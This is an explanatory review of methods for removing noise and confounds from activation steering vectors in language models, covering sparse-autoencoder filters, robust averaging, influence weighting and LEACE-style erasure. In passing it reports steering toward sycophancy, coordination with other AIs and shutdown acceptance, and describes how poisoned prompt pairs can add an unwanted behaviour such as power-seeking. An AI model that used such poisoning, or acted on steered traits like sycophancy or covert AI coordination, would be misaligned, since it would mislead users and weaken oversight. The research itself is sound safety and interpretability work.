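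## Can sparse autoencoders filter out the noise?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split a concept vector into thousands of parts, so a researcher can shrink the parts that look like noise and keep the rest. In published tests, vectors filtered this way often steer better than ordinary difference-in-means vectors, though most of the gains are small. A filter based on statistics also can't separate a concept from a confound, because both differ between the positive and negative prompts.

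### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list a, in which almost every entry is zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate hidden state ĥ:

a = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in many SAEs it does the same to small positive ones. Each entry j has its own direction wⱼ in the model's hidden space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results. The reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ, is the part of h that the decoder fails to reproduce. The SAE that Zhao and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 entries. Ideally, each entry responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or profanity.

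Suppose a researcher encodes every prompt and averages each entry over the positive prompts and over the negative ones. Let Δaⱼ be the gap between the two averages for entry j, and let Δε be the same gap for the reconstruction error. The constant b_dec cancels, so the ordinary difference-in-means vector is exactly

v = Σⱼ Δaⱼ wⱼ + Δε

Filtering means removing or rescaling some of the terms in this sum.

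### How SDCV chooses what to keep

Zhao and colleagues call their method SDCV, for Sparse Autoencoder-Denoised Concept Vectors. In the version from May 2025, they rank the entries by the size of the gap, |Δaⱼ|, and keep the top k. They set the other entries to zero in every prompt, decode, and add back each prompt's reconstruction error. They then compute the concept vector from the rebuilt hidden states, using either difference-in-means or a linear probe. With difference-in-means, the only effect of this filtering is to delete the terms with small gaps from the sum.

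Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, describes another form of SDCV, which also considers how much each entry varies within the positive and negative sets:

scoreⱼ = |Δaⱼ| / (Vⱼ⁺ + Vⱼ⁻)

Here Vⱼ⁺ and Vⱼ⁻ are the variances of entry j in the two sets. This form multiplies the k entries with the highest scores by a factor m and leaves the rest unchanged. It then decodes, adds back the reconstruction error and recomputes the vector, which comes to

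v + (m − 1) Σ Δaⱼ wⱼ

with the sum running over the k chosen entries. Nothing disappears from the vector in this form. The chosen entries grow until they outweigh the others.

A made-up example shows the difference between the two rules. Suppose an SAE has only three entries, with directions at right angles to each other, and its reconstruction error is the same for the positive and negative prompts. The positive prompts are questions in French and the negative ones are questions in English, but the French set happens to include more questions about gardening.

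| Entry | French mean | English mean | Variance in each set | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Gardening | 7 | 2 | 40 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The ordinary vector is (4, 5, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the direction for French text. Ranking by the gap and keeping one entry leaves only gardening, so the similarity falls to zero. Keeping two entries removes formal tone and hardly changes the similarity. Ranking by the score puts French text first, because gardening varies so much within each set. Multiplying the French text entry by 4 gives (16, 5, 1), and the similarity rises to 0.95.

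Now suppose the French questions are consistently more about gardening, so the variance of the gardening entry is 1 instead of 40. Its score becomes 2.5, the highest of the three. The method then multiplies the gardening entry by 4, giving (4, 20, 1), and the similarity with French text drops to 0.20. A confound that every pair shares has a large gap and little variation, so it gets a high score. Filtering by score therefore can't replace balancing the prompts.

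The score also depends on the scale of an entry's activations. Halving them all halves the gap but cuts the variances to a quarter, so the score doubles. Entries with weak activations may therefore rank too high. Morise's main text describes dividing by the standard deviation, which would avoid this problem, but the formula in the appendix uses the variances.

### What the tests of SDCV found

Zhao and colleagues tested the May 2025 version on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behaviour, they steered the model on 50 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer showed the behaviour. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that did, compared with no steering, so one answer changes it by 2 percentage points. They tried four values of k, from 1,000 to 10,000. The table gives the difference-in-means results, both averaged over the four values and for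 the best k.

| Behaviour | Ordinary vector | SDCV, average | SDCV, best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38% | 40.5% | 46% |
| Refusing requests | 34% | 29% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22.5% | 26% |
| Accepting shutdown | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| Preferring rewards now | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Accepting changes by humans | 14% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Average | 19.7% | 21.8% | 25.7% |

SDCV gains 6 points on average, or three answers out of 50, with the best k for each behaviour. But the best k differs between behaviours, and the paper describes only training and test questions, with no validation set for choosing k. A researcher who picked k without seeing the test results could expect a gain closer to 2 points. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the steering strength either.

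With linear probes, the average over the four values of k was 14.1%, below the 17.3% for ordinary probes. Choosing the best k for each behaviour would raise the average to 18.3%. The paper also claims margins of more than 10 points for coordination and for preferring rewards now. Comparing SDCV with the ordinary version of the same kind of vector gives a gain of at most 8 points for either behaviour. Larger margins appear only when SDCV with one kind of vector is compared with the ordinary version of the other kind.

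Zhao and colleagues tested three of the behaviours in Gemma-2-2B with 10 to 100 entries. The best setting raised difference-in-means from 14% to 24% on coordination and from 8% to 16% on preferring immediate rewards, but no setting improved on the 10% for accepting shutdown. The average gain over all settings was 1.5 points.

To check that the discarded entries are noise, the researchers put them back at strengths of 4, 8 and 12 and compared the resulting vectors with SDCV, where their strength is 0. Steering generally got worse as the strength rose, although it sometimes improved slightly. This suggests that the discarded entries contribute less to the behaviour than the ones SDCV keeps. It is weaker evidence that removing them helps, because their strength in the ordinary vector is 1, and the test included no strengths between 0 and 4. Multiplying thousands of entries by 12 can also make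 the vector much longer, and a vector that is too long can spoil the answers whatever it represents.

Zhao and colleagues pair the same question with two different answers, so the topic of the question largely cancels, although they attribute the noise to diverse data. They also had 290 to 1,000 training questions per behaviour. Under the simple signal-to-noise model, with noise six times as long as the signal, that many pairs already give an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. SDCV can therefore improve the direction only a little by removing random noise, and it tends to keep any confounds.

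### Removing entries by meaning

A filter should help more when there are few pairs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used only 50 pairs per behaviour in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*. They argue that activation statistics are unreliable in such small samples and that ranking by them often selects entries for punctuation or common function words. Their method, SAE-RSV, selects entries by their meaning instead.

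The method starts with the ordinary difference-in-means vector and lists the SAE entries that are more active on the positive prompts. Each entry has a short description of what activates it, and GPT-4o-mini uses this description to classify the entry as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour. For a preference for immediate rewards, for example, it accepted "urgency and limited time" and rejected "numeric values or statistical data".

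On average, it judged 104 entries irrelevant and only 7.6 relevant, so about 93% of the listed entries counted as noise. The researchers then looked for relevant entries that their 50 pairs had missed. They compared the descriptions of unused entries with those of the accepted and rejected ones, and had candidates with suitable descriptions checked again. This added about ten entries per behaviour. The final vector is

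v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

where v_noise is a weighted average of the directions for the rejected entries, v_useful is the plain average of the added ones, and the three α values set their strengths.

The weights in v_noise depend on how active each entry is on the positive prompts, not on the gap between the positive and negative prompts. Suppose an entry for question marks averages 10 on the positive prompts and 9.9 on the negative prompts. It contributes only 0.1 to the ordinary vector but has a weight of 10 in v_noise, so subtracting v_noise can push the vector away from question marks instead of just removing their contribution.

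Wang and colleagues tested five behaviours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 50 open-ended questions each. Here the success rate is the share of all answers that show the behaviour, averaged over the five behaviours.

| Vector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% |
| Ordinary difference-in-means | 45.6% |
| Irrelevant entries subtracted | 49.2% |
| Relevant entries added | 52.8% |
| Both | 56.4% |

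Removing noise accounts for 3.6 points, which is fewer than two answers out of 50 for each behaviour. Adding new entries helped twice as much, but the method finds those entries from descriptions, not from the prompt pairs. Most of the improvement therefore supports using an SAE as a source of extra directions rather than as a filter for the pairs.

The headline figures probably overstate the method's benefit too, because Wang and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each behaviour. For accepting changes by humans, they report results for 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃. Their main comparison uses the highest score, 98%, but the average is 90.4%. The ordinary vector scored 86% and the unsteered model 88%.

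They also varied the number of pairs for sycophancy. With only 10 pairs, SAE-RSV did as well as ordinary difference-in-means did with 1,000, which would be useful if it held for other behaviours. Its advantage stayed about the same with 10, 50 and 1,000 pairs. If the method worked mainly by removing random noise, the advantage should shrink as more pairs average that noise away. The extra entries or the removal of confounds may explain why it didn't.

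Judging entries by meaning can in principle remove a confound, because an entry described as "expressions of gratitude" looks irrelevant even if it separates the two sets cleanly. This is the main advantage over SDCV, but Wang and colleagues didn't include SDCV in their comparison. They did include SRPS, another method that selects SAE entries by their activations, and it averaged 39.2%, barely above the unsteered model. This result supports their doubts about statistical selection with 50 pairs.

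The weakness of this approach is that an entry's description may not reveal how the entry affects the output. Morise selected SAE entries to make a model's answers safer and inspected the ten most influential. Four responded to dangerous content or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six responded mostly to conversational phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so a judge looking for safety-related entries would probably reject them. Yet the vector built from all ten improved safety more than the other steering methods tested.

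### Choosing entries by information

Morise's own method, DESSIRT, considers how often an entry is active instead of how strongly. For each entry, it measures how much a single yes-or-no observation, whether the entry is active, reveals about which of two sets a text comes from. If the entry is active in a share p of one set and q of the other, the information is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

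where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event, in bits. This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. An entry that is active in 90% of French texts and 10% of English ones provides 0.53 bits. With 60% and 40% it provides only 0.03, and with equal shares it provides nothing.

DESSIRT looks for a vector that would make the model's pattern of active entries resemble the pattern in a set of target texts, rather than simply keeping the entries with the most information. It builds the vector one entry at a time. It estimates how adding each direction would change the activity of every other entry, then picks the direction that most reduces the total divergence. It is therefore unlikely to count two entries with nearly parallel directions twice. A limit on each new entry's effect makes the method less likely to produce a vector that would push the model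 away from normal text.

Morise compared how well DESSIRT and SDCV could steer a model to ask a particular type of question about a debate topic. There were seven types, including questions about causes, evidence and alternatives. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DESSIRT did better on six of them. When the target was a question asking for evidence, DESSIRT produced one 85% of the time, compared with 49% for SDCV. The exception was questions about scope, where SDCV succeeded 72.5% of the time and DESSIRT 49.5%.

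In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the difference depended on the layer. These are averages over the seven types, counting only settings that kept the output well formed:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| DESSIRT | 87% | 95% |
| SDCV | 86% | 88% |

At layer 31, three quarters of the gap comes from the questions about scope. Asking for the question type in the prompt averaged 82%. Morise reports the best steering strength for each method and question type, and for DESSIRT also the better of two values for its limit, which gives it a small advantage.

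DESSIRT thus seems at least as good as SDCV and sometimes much better. But the experiment gives little evidence about filtering noise from a small set of pairs, because each question type had more than 10,000 example texts. The comparison on question types also didn't include an ordinary difference-in-means vector, so we can't tell whether either SAE method beats plain averaging there.

### Including neighbouring entries

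SAEs often split one concept across several entries. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) gives an example from steering a model away from toxic text. One entry responds to "expressions of strong frustration or anger", and another with a somewhat similar direction responds to "profanity and strong negative emotions". A statistical ranking may put one near the top and the other far down, even if both are useful for steering.

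Their method, NIFS, works with any ranking. To select k entries, it first takes the top 2k as candidates. It goes down this list from the top, adding each entry along with the few candidates whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to it, until it has k entries in total. It then reduces the weight of each added neighbour in proportion to how much its direction differs from the original entry's.

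Liu and colleagues tested four ranking rules on three tasks: making a model follow the prompt when it contradicts what the model has learned, making text more positive, and making it less toxic. One rule ranks entries by the difference in their average activations, as SDCV did in May 2025. The table compares this rule with ordinary difference-in-means, which uses no SAE.

| Model and task | Ordinary vector | Largest gaps | With neighbours |
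|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, following the prompt | 63.6% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, positive text | 45.0% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | 67.9% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, following the prompt | 60.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, positive text | 42.5% | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text | 70.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |

Selecting entries beat the ordinary vector in five of the six cases, by as much as 15 points. This is better evidence for SAE filtering than the original SDCV results, but some of the gain may have other causes. Liu and colleagues chose the number of entries for each SAE method from its performance on these same tasks. Their SAE vectors also weight each entry by its average activation instead of its gap, so filtering is not the only difference from the ordinary vector. On positive text, the largest gain came with a drop in Llama's fluency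 score from 4.37 to 3.98. In the toxicity task, they used only 100 entries because selecting more made Llama's output meaningless, and meaningless text easily passes as non-toxic.

Adding neighbours improved all four ranking rules on every task in both models. The average gain was 1.4 points, and 17 of the 24 improvements were significant at p < 0.1, a fairly lenient threshold. In a toxicity test on Gemma-2-2B, replacing the neighbours with random candidates lowered the average success rate from 69.9% to 66.4%, so the similarity of the directions seems to matter. The comparison doesn't include SDCV itself.

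Using neighbours can't correct a poor ranking. For the toxicity task, the entry with the third-largest gap responds to "medical test results and their implications", and the first neighbour that NIFS lists for it responds to punctuation. Like SDCV, NIFS strengthens whatever consistently separates the two sets.

### Do SAEs work on differences?

There is also an objection to using SAEs on concept vectors at all, which Mayne, Yang and Mahdi raised in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (2024). Ordinary SAEs are trained on hidden states, but a concept vector is a difference between hidden states, so it doesn't resemble the SAE's training data. It can also have negative components, which the encoder can't represent. If an entry averages 2 on the positive prompts and 5 on the negative ones, its gap is −3, but putting the difference vector through the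 encoder would typically turn that into zero.

SDCV avoids this because it encodes the positive and negative prompts separately and then subtracts, so it can keep a gap of −3. SAE-RSV also encodes the prompts separately, but it then examines only entries with positive gaps. If the negative prompts contained the word "not" more often, as in some of the faulty pairs described earlier, it would skip the entry for negation, and the confound would stay in the vector.

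Encoding each prompt in a near-identical pair separately can add noise that wasn't in the activations. Many SAEs set an entry to zero below a threshold and leave it unchanged above it. Suppose the threshold is 1, and a one-word edit moves the value from 0.99 to 1.01. The hidden state hardly changes, but the entry jumps from 0 to 1.01. If the entry is left unaltered, adding back the reconstruction error cancels this jump, because the decoded state and the error always sum to the true hidden state. But if a method multiplies the entry by 10, the jump becomes 10.1, and the error still corrects only for the original 1.01. Averaging over many pairs should reduce the effect, but none of these studies measured its size.

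The most direct answer to the objection is to train the SAE on differences. Joshi and colleagues did this in 2025 with Sparse Shift Autoencoders, which they tested on pairs that mix changes of language and gender. Suppose one pair changes only the language, another only the gender, and a third both. If the language direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0, 1), the difference vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their average is about (0.67, 0.67), an equal mixture of the two concepts. An autoencoder that must reconstruct each difference from as few entries as possible can learn one entry for language and one for gender.

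This works only because the two changes don't always occur together. If every pair changed both, every difference would be (1, 1), and a single entry would describe the data perfectly. The autoencoder can separate an unintended difference from the concept if it appears in only some of the pairs, but not if it appears in all of them, so varying the unwanted features between pairs helps.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* also trains its SAE on differences, using the matched activations described earlier. In one experiment, the positive texts are medical answers and the negative texts are general ones. In the other, the positive texts are unsafe answers and the negative texts are safe ones. The SAE has far fewer entries than an ordinary one, since a single dataset should contain a limited number of differences. The researchers also drop the constant b_dec from the decoder and don't centre the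 data, so the decoder rebuilds each difference only by adding up learned directions. The entries still can't be negative, but a decrease can have its own direction, such as "less formal", which answers the objection about negative components.

To find out what a learned direction represents, the researchers steer the model with it and have a language model compare the answers with unsteered ones. This tests the direction's effect on the output, which a description based on what activates an entry may miss. They then filter the directions in three steps:

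1. Several language models decide whether the effect is relevant to the positive texts.
2. A language model scores from 0 to 2 how well the direction produces the described effect on new instructions, and directions must average more than 1.
3. The judges vote for directions with distinct effects, and a direction needs more than half of the votes.

The paper treats this filtering as essential to the method, because some learned directions capture pure noise or slight changes in style. Training on differences does not by itself separate signal from noise, and the quality of the final set depends partly on the judges.

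In the experiment with unsafe answers, decomposing the ordinary difference-in-means vector for unsafe text revealed components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. These components probably appear because the unsafe answers often follow harmful requests, and a model trained to refuse such requests reacts to them even while processing someone else's compliant answer. Pairing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request would remove much of this difference before any SAE is used.

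## Can noise be filtered without a sparse autoencoder?

Several methods simpler than a sparse autoencoder reduce noise, and plain averaging is already a good one. A researcher can also give less weight to unusual pairs, give more weight to clear examples of the concept, or subtract a known unwanted direction. Reweighting helps mainly with noise that varies between pairs. Subtracting a direction can remove a confound that every pair shares, but it requires separate data on that confound.

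### Mean, principal component or classifier?

Noise affects the mean difference, the first principal component and a classifier's weights differently. Random differences partly cancel in the mean, but they add up in the principal component because it depends on squared projections.

Suppose the concept contributes 3 to every difference vector, while topic contributes +4 or −4 at random along a perpendicular direction. The average square is 9 for the concept and 16 for topic, so the first principal component computed without centring will point along topic, and adding more pairs won't change that. Averaging 100 pairs shrinks the topic part to about 0.4, so the mean has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the concept direction. With centring, the first principal component misses the concept completely, because subtracting the mean removes any contribution that is the same in every pair.

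A classifier starts out in the right direction, since Im and Li show that its first training step from zero weights points close to the mean difference. With zero weights, logistic regression gives every example a probability of 0.5, so the first step adds all the positive activations and subtracts all the negative ones with equal weight. Later steps depend more on examples that the classifier still gets wrong or nearly wrong, so a few unusual examples can change the direction, especially in a small dataset.

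Im and Li compared the methods on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, using validation questions to set each vector's strength. The table shows how often the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour, averaged over the seven.

| Vector | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 74.9% | 18.3% | 56.6 |
| Classifier | 56.9% | 28.0% | 28.9 |
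| First component of the differences | 53.4% | 40.6% | 12.9 |
| First component of the activations | 53.1% | 44.6% | 8.6 |

Some of these gaps may have arisen because some vectors were too short. Im and Li scaled the components to a length of 1 and the classifier's vector to the standard deviation along it, and they tried no multiplier above 3. Their plots for one behaviour, corrigibility, suggest that length was the main problem with the classifier's vector, because its direction was similar to the mean difference. The components also had the wrong direction, since they were almost at right angles to the line along which the two classes differed.

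In open-ended answers, the mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. The classifier's average effect was larger, at 1.65 points on a 10-point scale compared with 1.09, but most of that came from corrigibility.

On questions where the model already preferred the intended answer, steering with the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 27 percentage points on average, while steering with the classifier's vector raised it by 8. The mean difference is the right size for moving a negative activation to the positive side, so it can push an already positive activation too far.

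Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, also found that a principal component can fail where a mean works. They steered a Qwen model towards simple or complex explanations and had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty from 1 to 10. Mean-difference vectors moved the rating between 2.85 and 8.00, but principal components only between 4.82 and 4.99. They attribute this to a shortage of data, and the component did better on formality, where they had 16,000 examples. But more data only makes the component more stable and doesn't change which direction varies most, so formality may have been a larger source of variation in that dataset.

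### Giving unusual pairs less weight

An ordinary mean counts every pair equally, so one extreme pair can change it a lot. If nine pairs differ by 1 along some direction and a badly written tenth pair differs by 21, the mean is 3. A robust mean limits the effect of extreme pairs. For example, if a pair is more than 2 away from the mean, we could multiply its weight by 2 divided by its distance. The tenth pair is 18 away, so its weight falls to one ninth, and the average falls to about 1.2.

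In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Oozeer, Namjoo and colleagues (2026) tested a more sophisticated robust mean, developed by Lee and Valiant. It also uses the ordinary mean to find the central region, and gives points outside that region less weight the farther away they are. They computed vectors for six behaviours in three models, using 800 training pairs per behaviour, and corrupted a growing share of the pairs. The ordinary mean mostly held up with up to 10–20% of the pairs corrupted.

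Random text did the least harm. Replacing some of the pairs with random characters shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction. A vector computed with the robust mean steered as well as one from clean data until more than 30% of the pairs were random.

Swapping the positive and negative prompts in some pairs did more damage. If a share p of the pairs is the wrong way round, the expected vector is

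(1 − 2p)v

so swapping 20% of them leaves 60% of its length, and swapping 40% leaves only 20%. Steering with the ordinary mean got much worse beyond 20%, while the robust mean nearly matched clean data until the share reached 40%.

Oozeer and colleagues set the steering strength using the clean vector, and they point out that adjusting it would undo most of this damage. That works if the vector has little noise. In the simple signal-to-noise model, though, swapping labels shrinks the signal but not the noise, and stronger steering would amplify both. With a signal of 1, noise of 6 and 800 pairs, swapping 40% of the labels lowers the accuracy from 0.98 to 0.69.

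Pairs that show a different behaviour can also change the vector's direction, and someone who could edit the dataset might use this to add an unwanted behaviour. The robust mean handled such pairs well when the two behaviours had roughly opposite vectors, but less reliably when the vectors were similar. When the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into a wealth-seeking dataset, the robust vector ended up closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did, because the method gave less weight to good pairs.

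Most of the other robust means that Oozeer and colleagues tried gave almost the same result as ordinary averaging. They suggest that the activations don't follow the bell curves these methods assume, and that having more dimensions than pairs makes the problem worse. Using about 8,000 pairs didn't solve it. Taking a robust mean of the difference vectors, instead of one for each class, usually removed less of the corruption. This is surprising, because subtracting first removes what the two prompts share and should make a bad pair easier to spot.

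Wang, Yao and Chen use a different robust average, the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the difference vectors. Before computing the median, they keep only the eight directions along which the difference vectors vary most. Their vectors come from running the same text through a model before and after a small amount of fine-tuning on a style, so the results may not carry over to prompt pairs.

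Replacing the median with a mean made little difference, lowering the difficulty rating for complex text from 8.42 to 8.24. Skipping the eight-direction filter had a larger effect. When steering towards simple text, it lowered the fluency rating from 8.41 to 7.31 and the scientific accuracy rating from 6.85 to 5.20. Like the centred component, the filter could discard a concept that contributes equally to every difference vector.

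### Giving clear examples more weight

Some examples express a concept more clearly than others. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) weight each example by how much training on it would make the model favour the concept. They estimate this effect from gradients, without training the model. Gradients show how a small change to each of the model's weights would change a chosen quantity.

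To define the concept, they use short prompts, each with two possible endings. For example, a prompt about looking out of a window ends with either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". For each prompt, they compute the gradient of the difference between the two endings' log probabilities, adjusted for length. As with activations, the subtraction should remove much of what is unrelated to the concept. They scale each gradient to length 1 and average the results to get q. When they used the scores to separate toxic from neutral text, using more than about 32 prompts improved the results little.

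The influence of an example z is then

I(z) = −qᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on the text z, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts z. The matrix G describes curvature, meaning how strongly different changes to the weights would affect the model's predictions on ordinary text. The term λI keeps the inverse stable. The inverse reduces the importance of changes that would disrupt many predictions, so an example scores highly if training on it would promote the concept without changing much else.

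Dixon and colleagues calculate the scores separately for each layer, standardise them and turn them into weights that add up to 1:

w(z) = exp(I(z)/τ) / Σ exp(I/τ)

A low τ puts almost all the weight on one example, and a high τ makes the weights nearly equal.

They added these weights to two existing steering methods, Act and LinEAS, which rescale and shift each number in the hidden state instead of adding one vector. The table shows the LinEAS results for making a model mention an object, such as a balloon, and for making it less toxic. MMLU is a general knowledge test with four choices per question.

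| Task and model | Success, equal weights | Success, influence weights | MMLU, equal weights | MMLU, influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the object, Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 58.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Mentioning the object, Llama-3.2-3B | 28.7% | 42.0% | 49.7% | 41.0% |
| Toxic output, Gemma-2-2B (lower is better) | 9.5% | 1.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Toxic output, Llama-3.2-3B (lower is better) | 10.1% | 5.2% | 55.4% | 55.4% |

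The toxicity results are the most convincing, because toxicity fell without any loss on MMLU. Act was less reliable. In Llama, adding the weights cut its success at mentioning the object from 25.1% to 2.9% and lowered the MMLU score to 28.9%, close to what guessing would score. In the truthfulness tests, the share of questions where the model ranked a correct answer first rose in all four comparisons with 32 pairs, but fell slightly in all four with 1,024.

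Uneven weights also make averaging less effective at reducing noise. In a test on 1,000 toxic comments, averaging with the middle-layer weights was equivalent to averaging only about 10 to 100 equally weighted examples. Under the simple model, this makes the random noise 3 to 10 times larger than equal weights would, so the heavily weighted examples need to show the concept much more clearly to compensate.

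Dixon and colleagues weight only one of the two sets, which can cause problems for matched pairs. If a question about gardening had a weight of 5% in the positive set and 1% in the negative set, its topic would no longer cancel out. Giving both prompts in a pair the same weight avoids this.

The researchers also ranked the examples with a score that takes less compute, the projection of each activation onto a mean-difference vector. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, so the influence scores contain different information. But the researchers didn't steer with weights based on the projections, so it isn't clear whether the gains depend on gradients and curvature.

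### Why new weights can't remove a shared confound

With a shared confound g of size k, a difference vector in the simple signal-to-noise model is

dᵢ = s·u + k·g + nᵢ

A weighted average, with weights that add up to 1, is then

Σ wᵢdᵢ = s·u + k·g + Σ wᵢnᵢ

The weights change only the last term. The confound keeps its full size k whichever pairs the researcher favours.

Weighting can help if the confound affects only some of the pairs. If a fifth of them have it, a robust mean may give those outliers less weight. If four fifths have it, the clean pairs are the outliers, and the method may discard the wrong pairs, as it did with wealth-seeking. If all the pairs share the confound, removing it requires either new pairs without it or a separate estimate of its direction.

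### Subtracting a known direction

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for friendliness, but the friendly prompts are also more informal. The researcher can write new pairs that differ only in formality, average their differences to get an informality vector g, and subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v′ = v − ((v·g)/(g·g)) g

This is an orthogonal projection. It removes the confound completely if g is exact, and it leaves the concept intact if the concept and confound directions are at right angles. If g has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true confound direction, about 44% of the confound's length remains.

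Directions that overlap are a bigger problem. Let friendliness be (1, 0) and informality (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the pairs contain two units of friendliness and one of informality, then

v = 2(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with friendliness. Projecting out informality gives (1.28, −0.96), and the similarity falls to 0.80, because the projection also removes the part of friendliness that points in the same direction as informality. In this example, the similarity after projection is 0.80 however much informality the pairs contain, so projecting helps only when the original vector's similarity is below 0.80.

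Subtracting the right amount of g works better. Here v − g is (2, 0), exactly the friendliness direction. The researcher can find this amount by labeling the original prompts for formality. If g is the full step from formal to informal, and 80% of the positive prompts but only 30% of the negative ones are informal, the amount to subtract is 0.5g. This assumes that informality has the same effect in friendly and neutral prompts.

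### Taking the spread of activations into account

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, developed a more careful way to remove a property from activations. They prove that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. LEACE makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Its formula is

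r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P selects the part associated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a property with two values, such as formal and informal, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − g · (gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how much of the property is present, and the method subtracts that amount of g.

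The earlier French and English questions show why LEACE can work better than an orthogonal projection. The language vector was (2, 1), and each step from one topic to the next was (1, 4). LEACE measures language along (4, −1), the direction that separated French from English perfectly, but corrects along (2, 1). This moves both the French and English gardening questions to (2, 0.5) and leaves the topic steps unchanged. Projecting out (2, 1) would also make the two versions of each question identical, but it would shorten each topic step from about 4.1 to 3.1.

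LEACE can also correct the vector in the friendliness example. If the researcher estimates g and Σ from texts where friendliness and informality vary independently, the fraction measures informality without counting friendliness, and the corrected vector is (2, 0). If friendly texts are almost always informal, g will contain friendliness too, and LEACE will remove both. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a related method, SPLINCE, which also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label, here friendliness. SPLINCE can't help if the two labels always agree, because it would have to remove and preserve the same information.

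Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, extend LEACE from removing a concept to replacing it with another. They also prove that orthogonal projection is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have a mean of zero, vary equally in every direction and have no correlations between dimensions. For one source concept and one target, their method amounts to

f(x) = x + (b − a) · (aᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

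where a is the covariance between the activations and the source concept's label, and b is the same for the target. The method measures how much of the source is present and replaces it with the target. Setting b to zero gives LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on an image generator by changing horses into motorcycles. Two methods that reverse the horse–motorcycle direction, ordinary steering and a version of LEACE, could both make the change. But they also altered pictures meant to show motorcycles, lowering an automatic score for how well those pictures matched "motorcycle" from 70.7 to about 53. With MidSteer, the score stayed at 70.7.

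The researchers tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest strength, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while ordinary steering raised it slightly to 0.380. Ordinary steering also cut the average score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, but MidSteer left it almost unchanged. However, MidSteer didn't make the answers more helpful.

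Both methods need a good estimate of Σ. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, this matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred pairs. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 examples for Σ but only 1,000 for the concepts' own covariances. The examples for Σ need no concept labels, so a researcher can take them from ordinary text and keep the matched pairs for estimating the concept and the confound.
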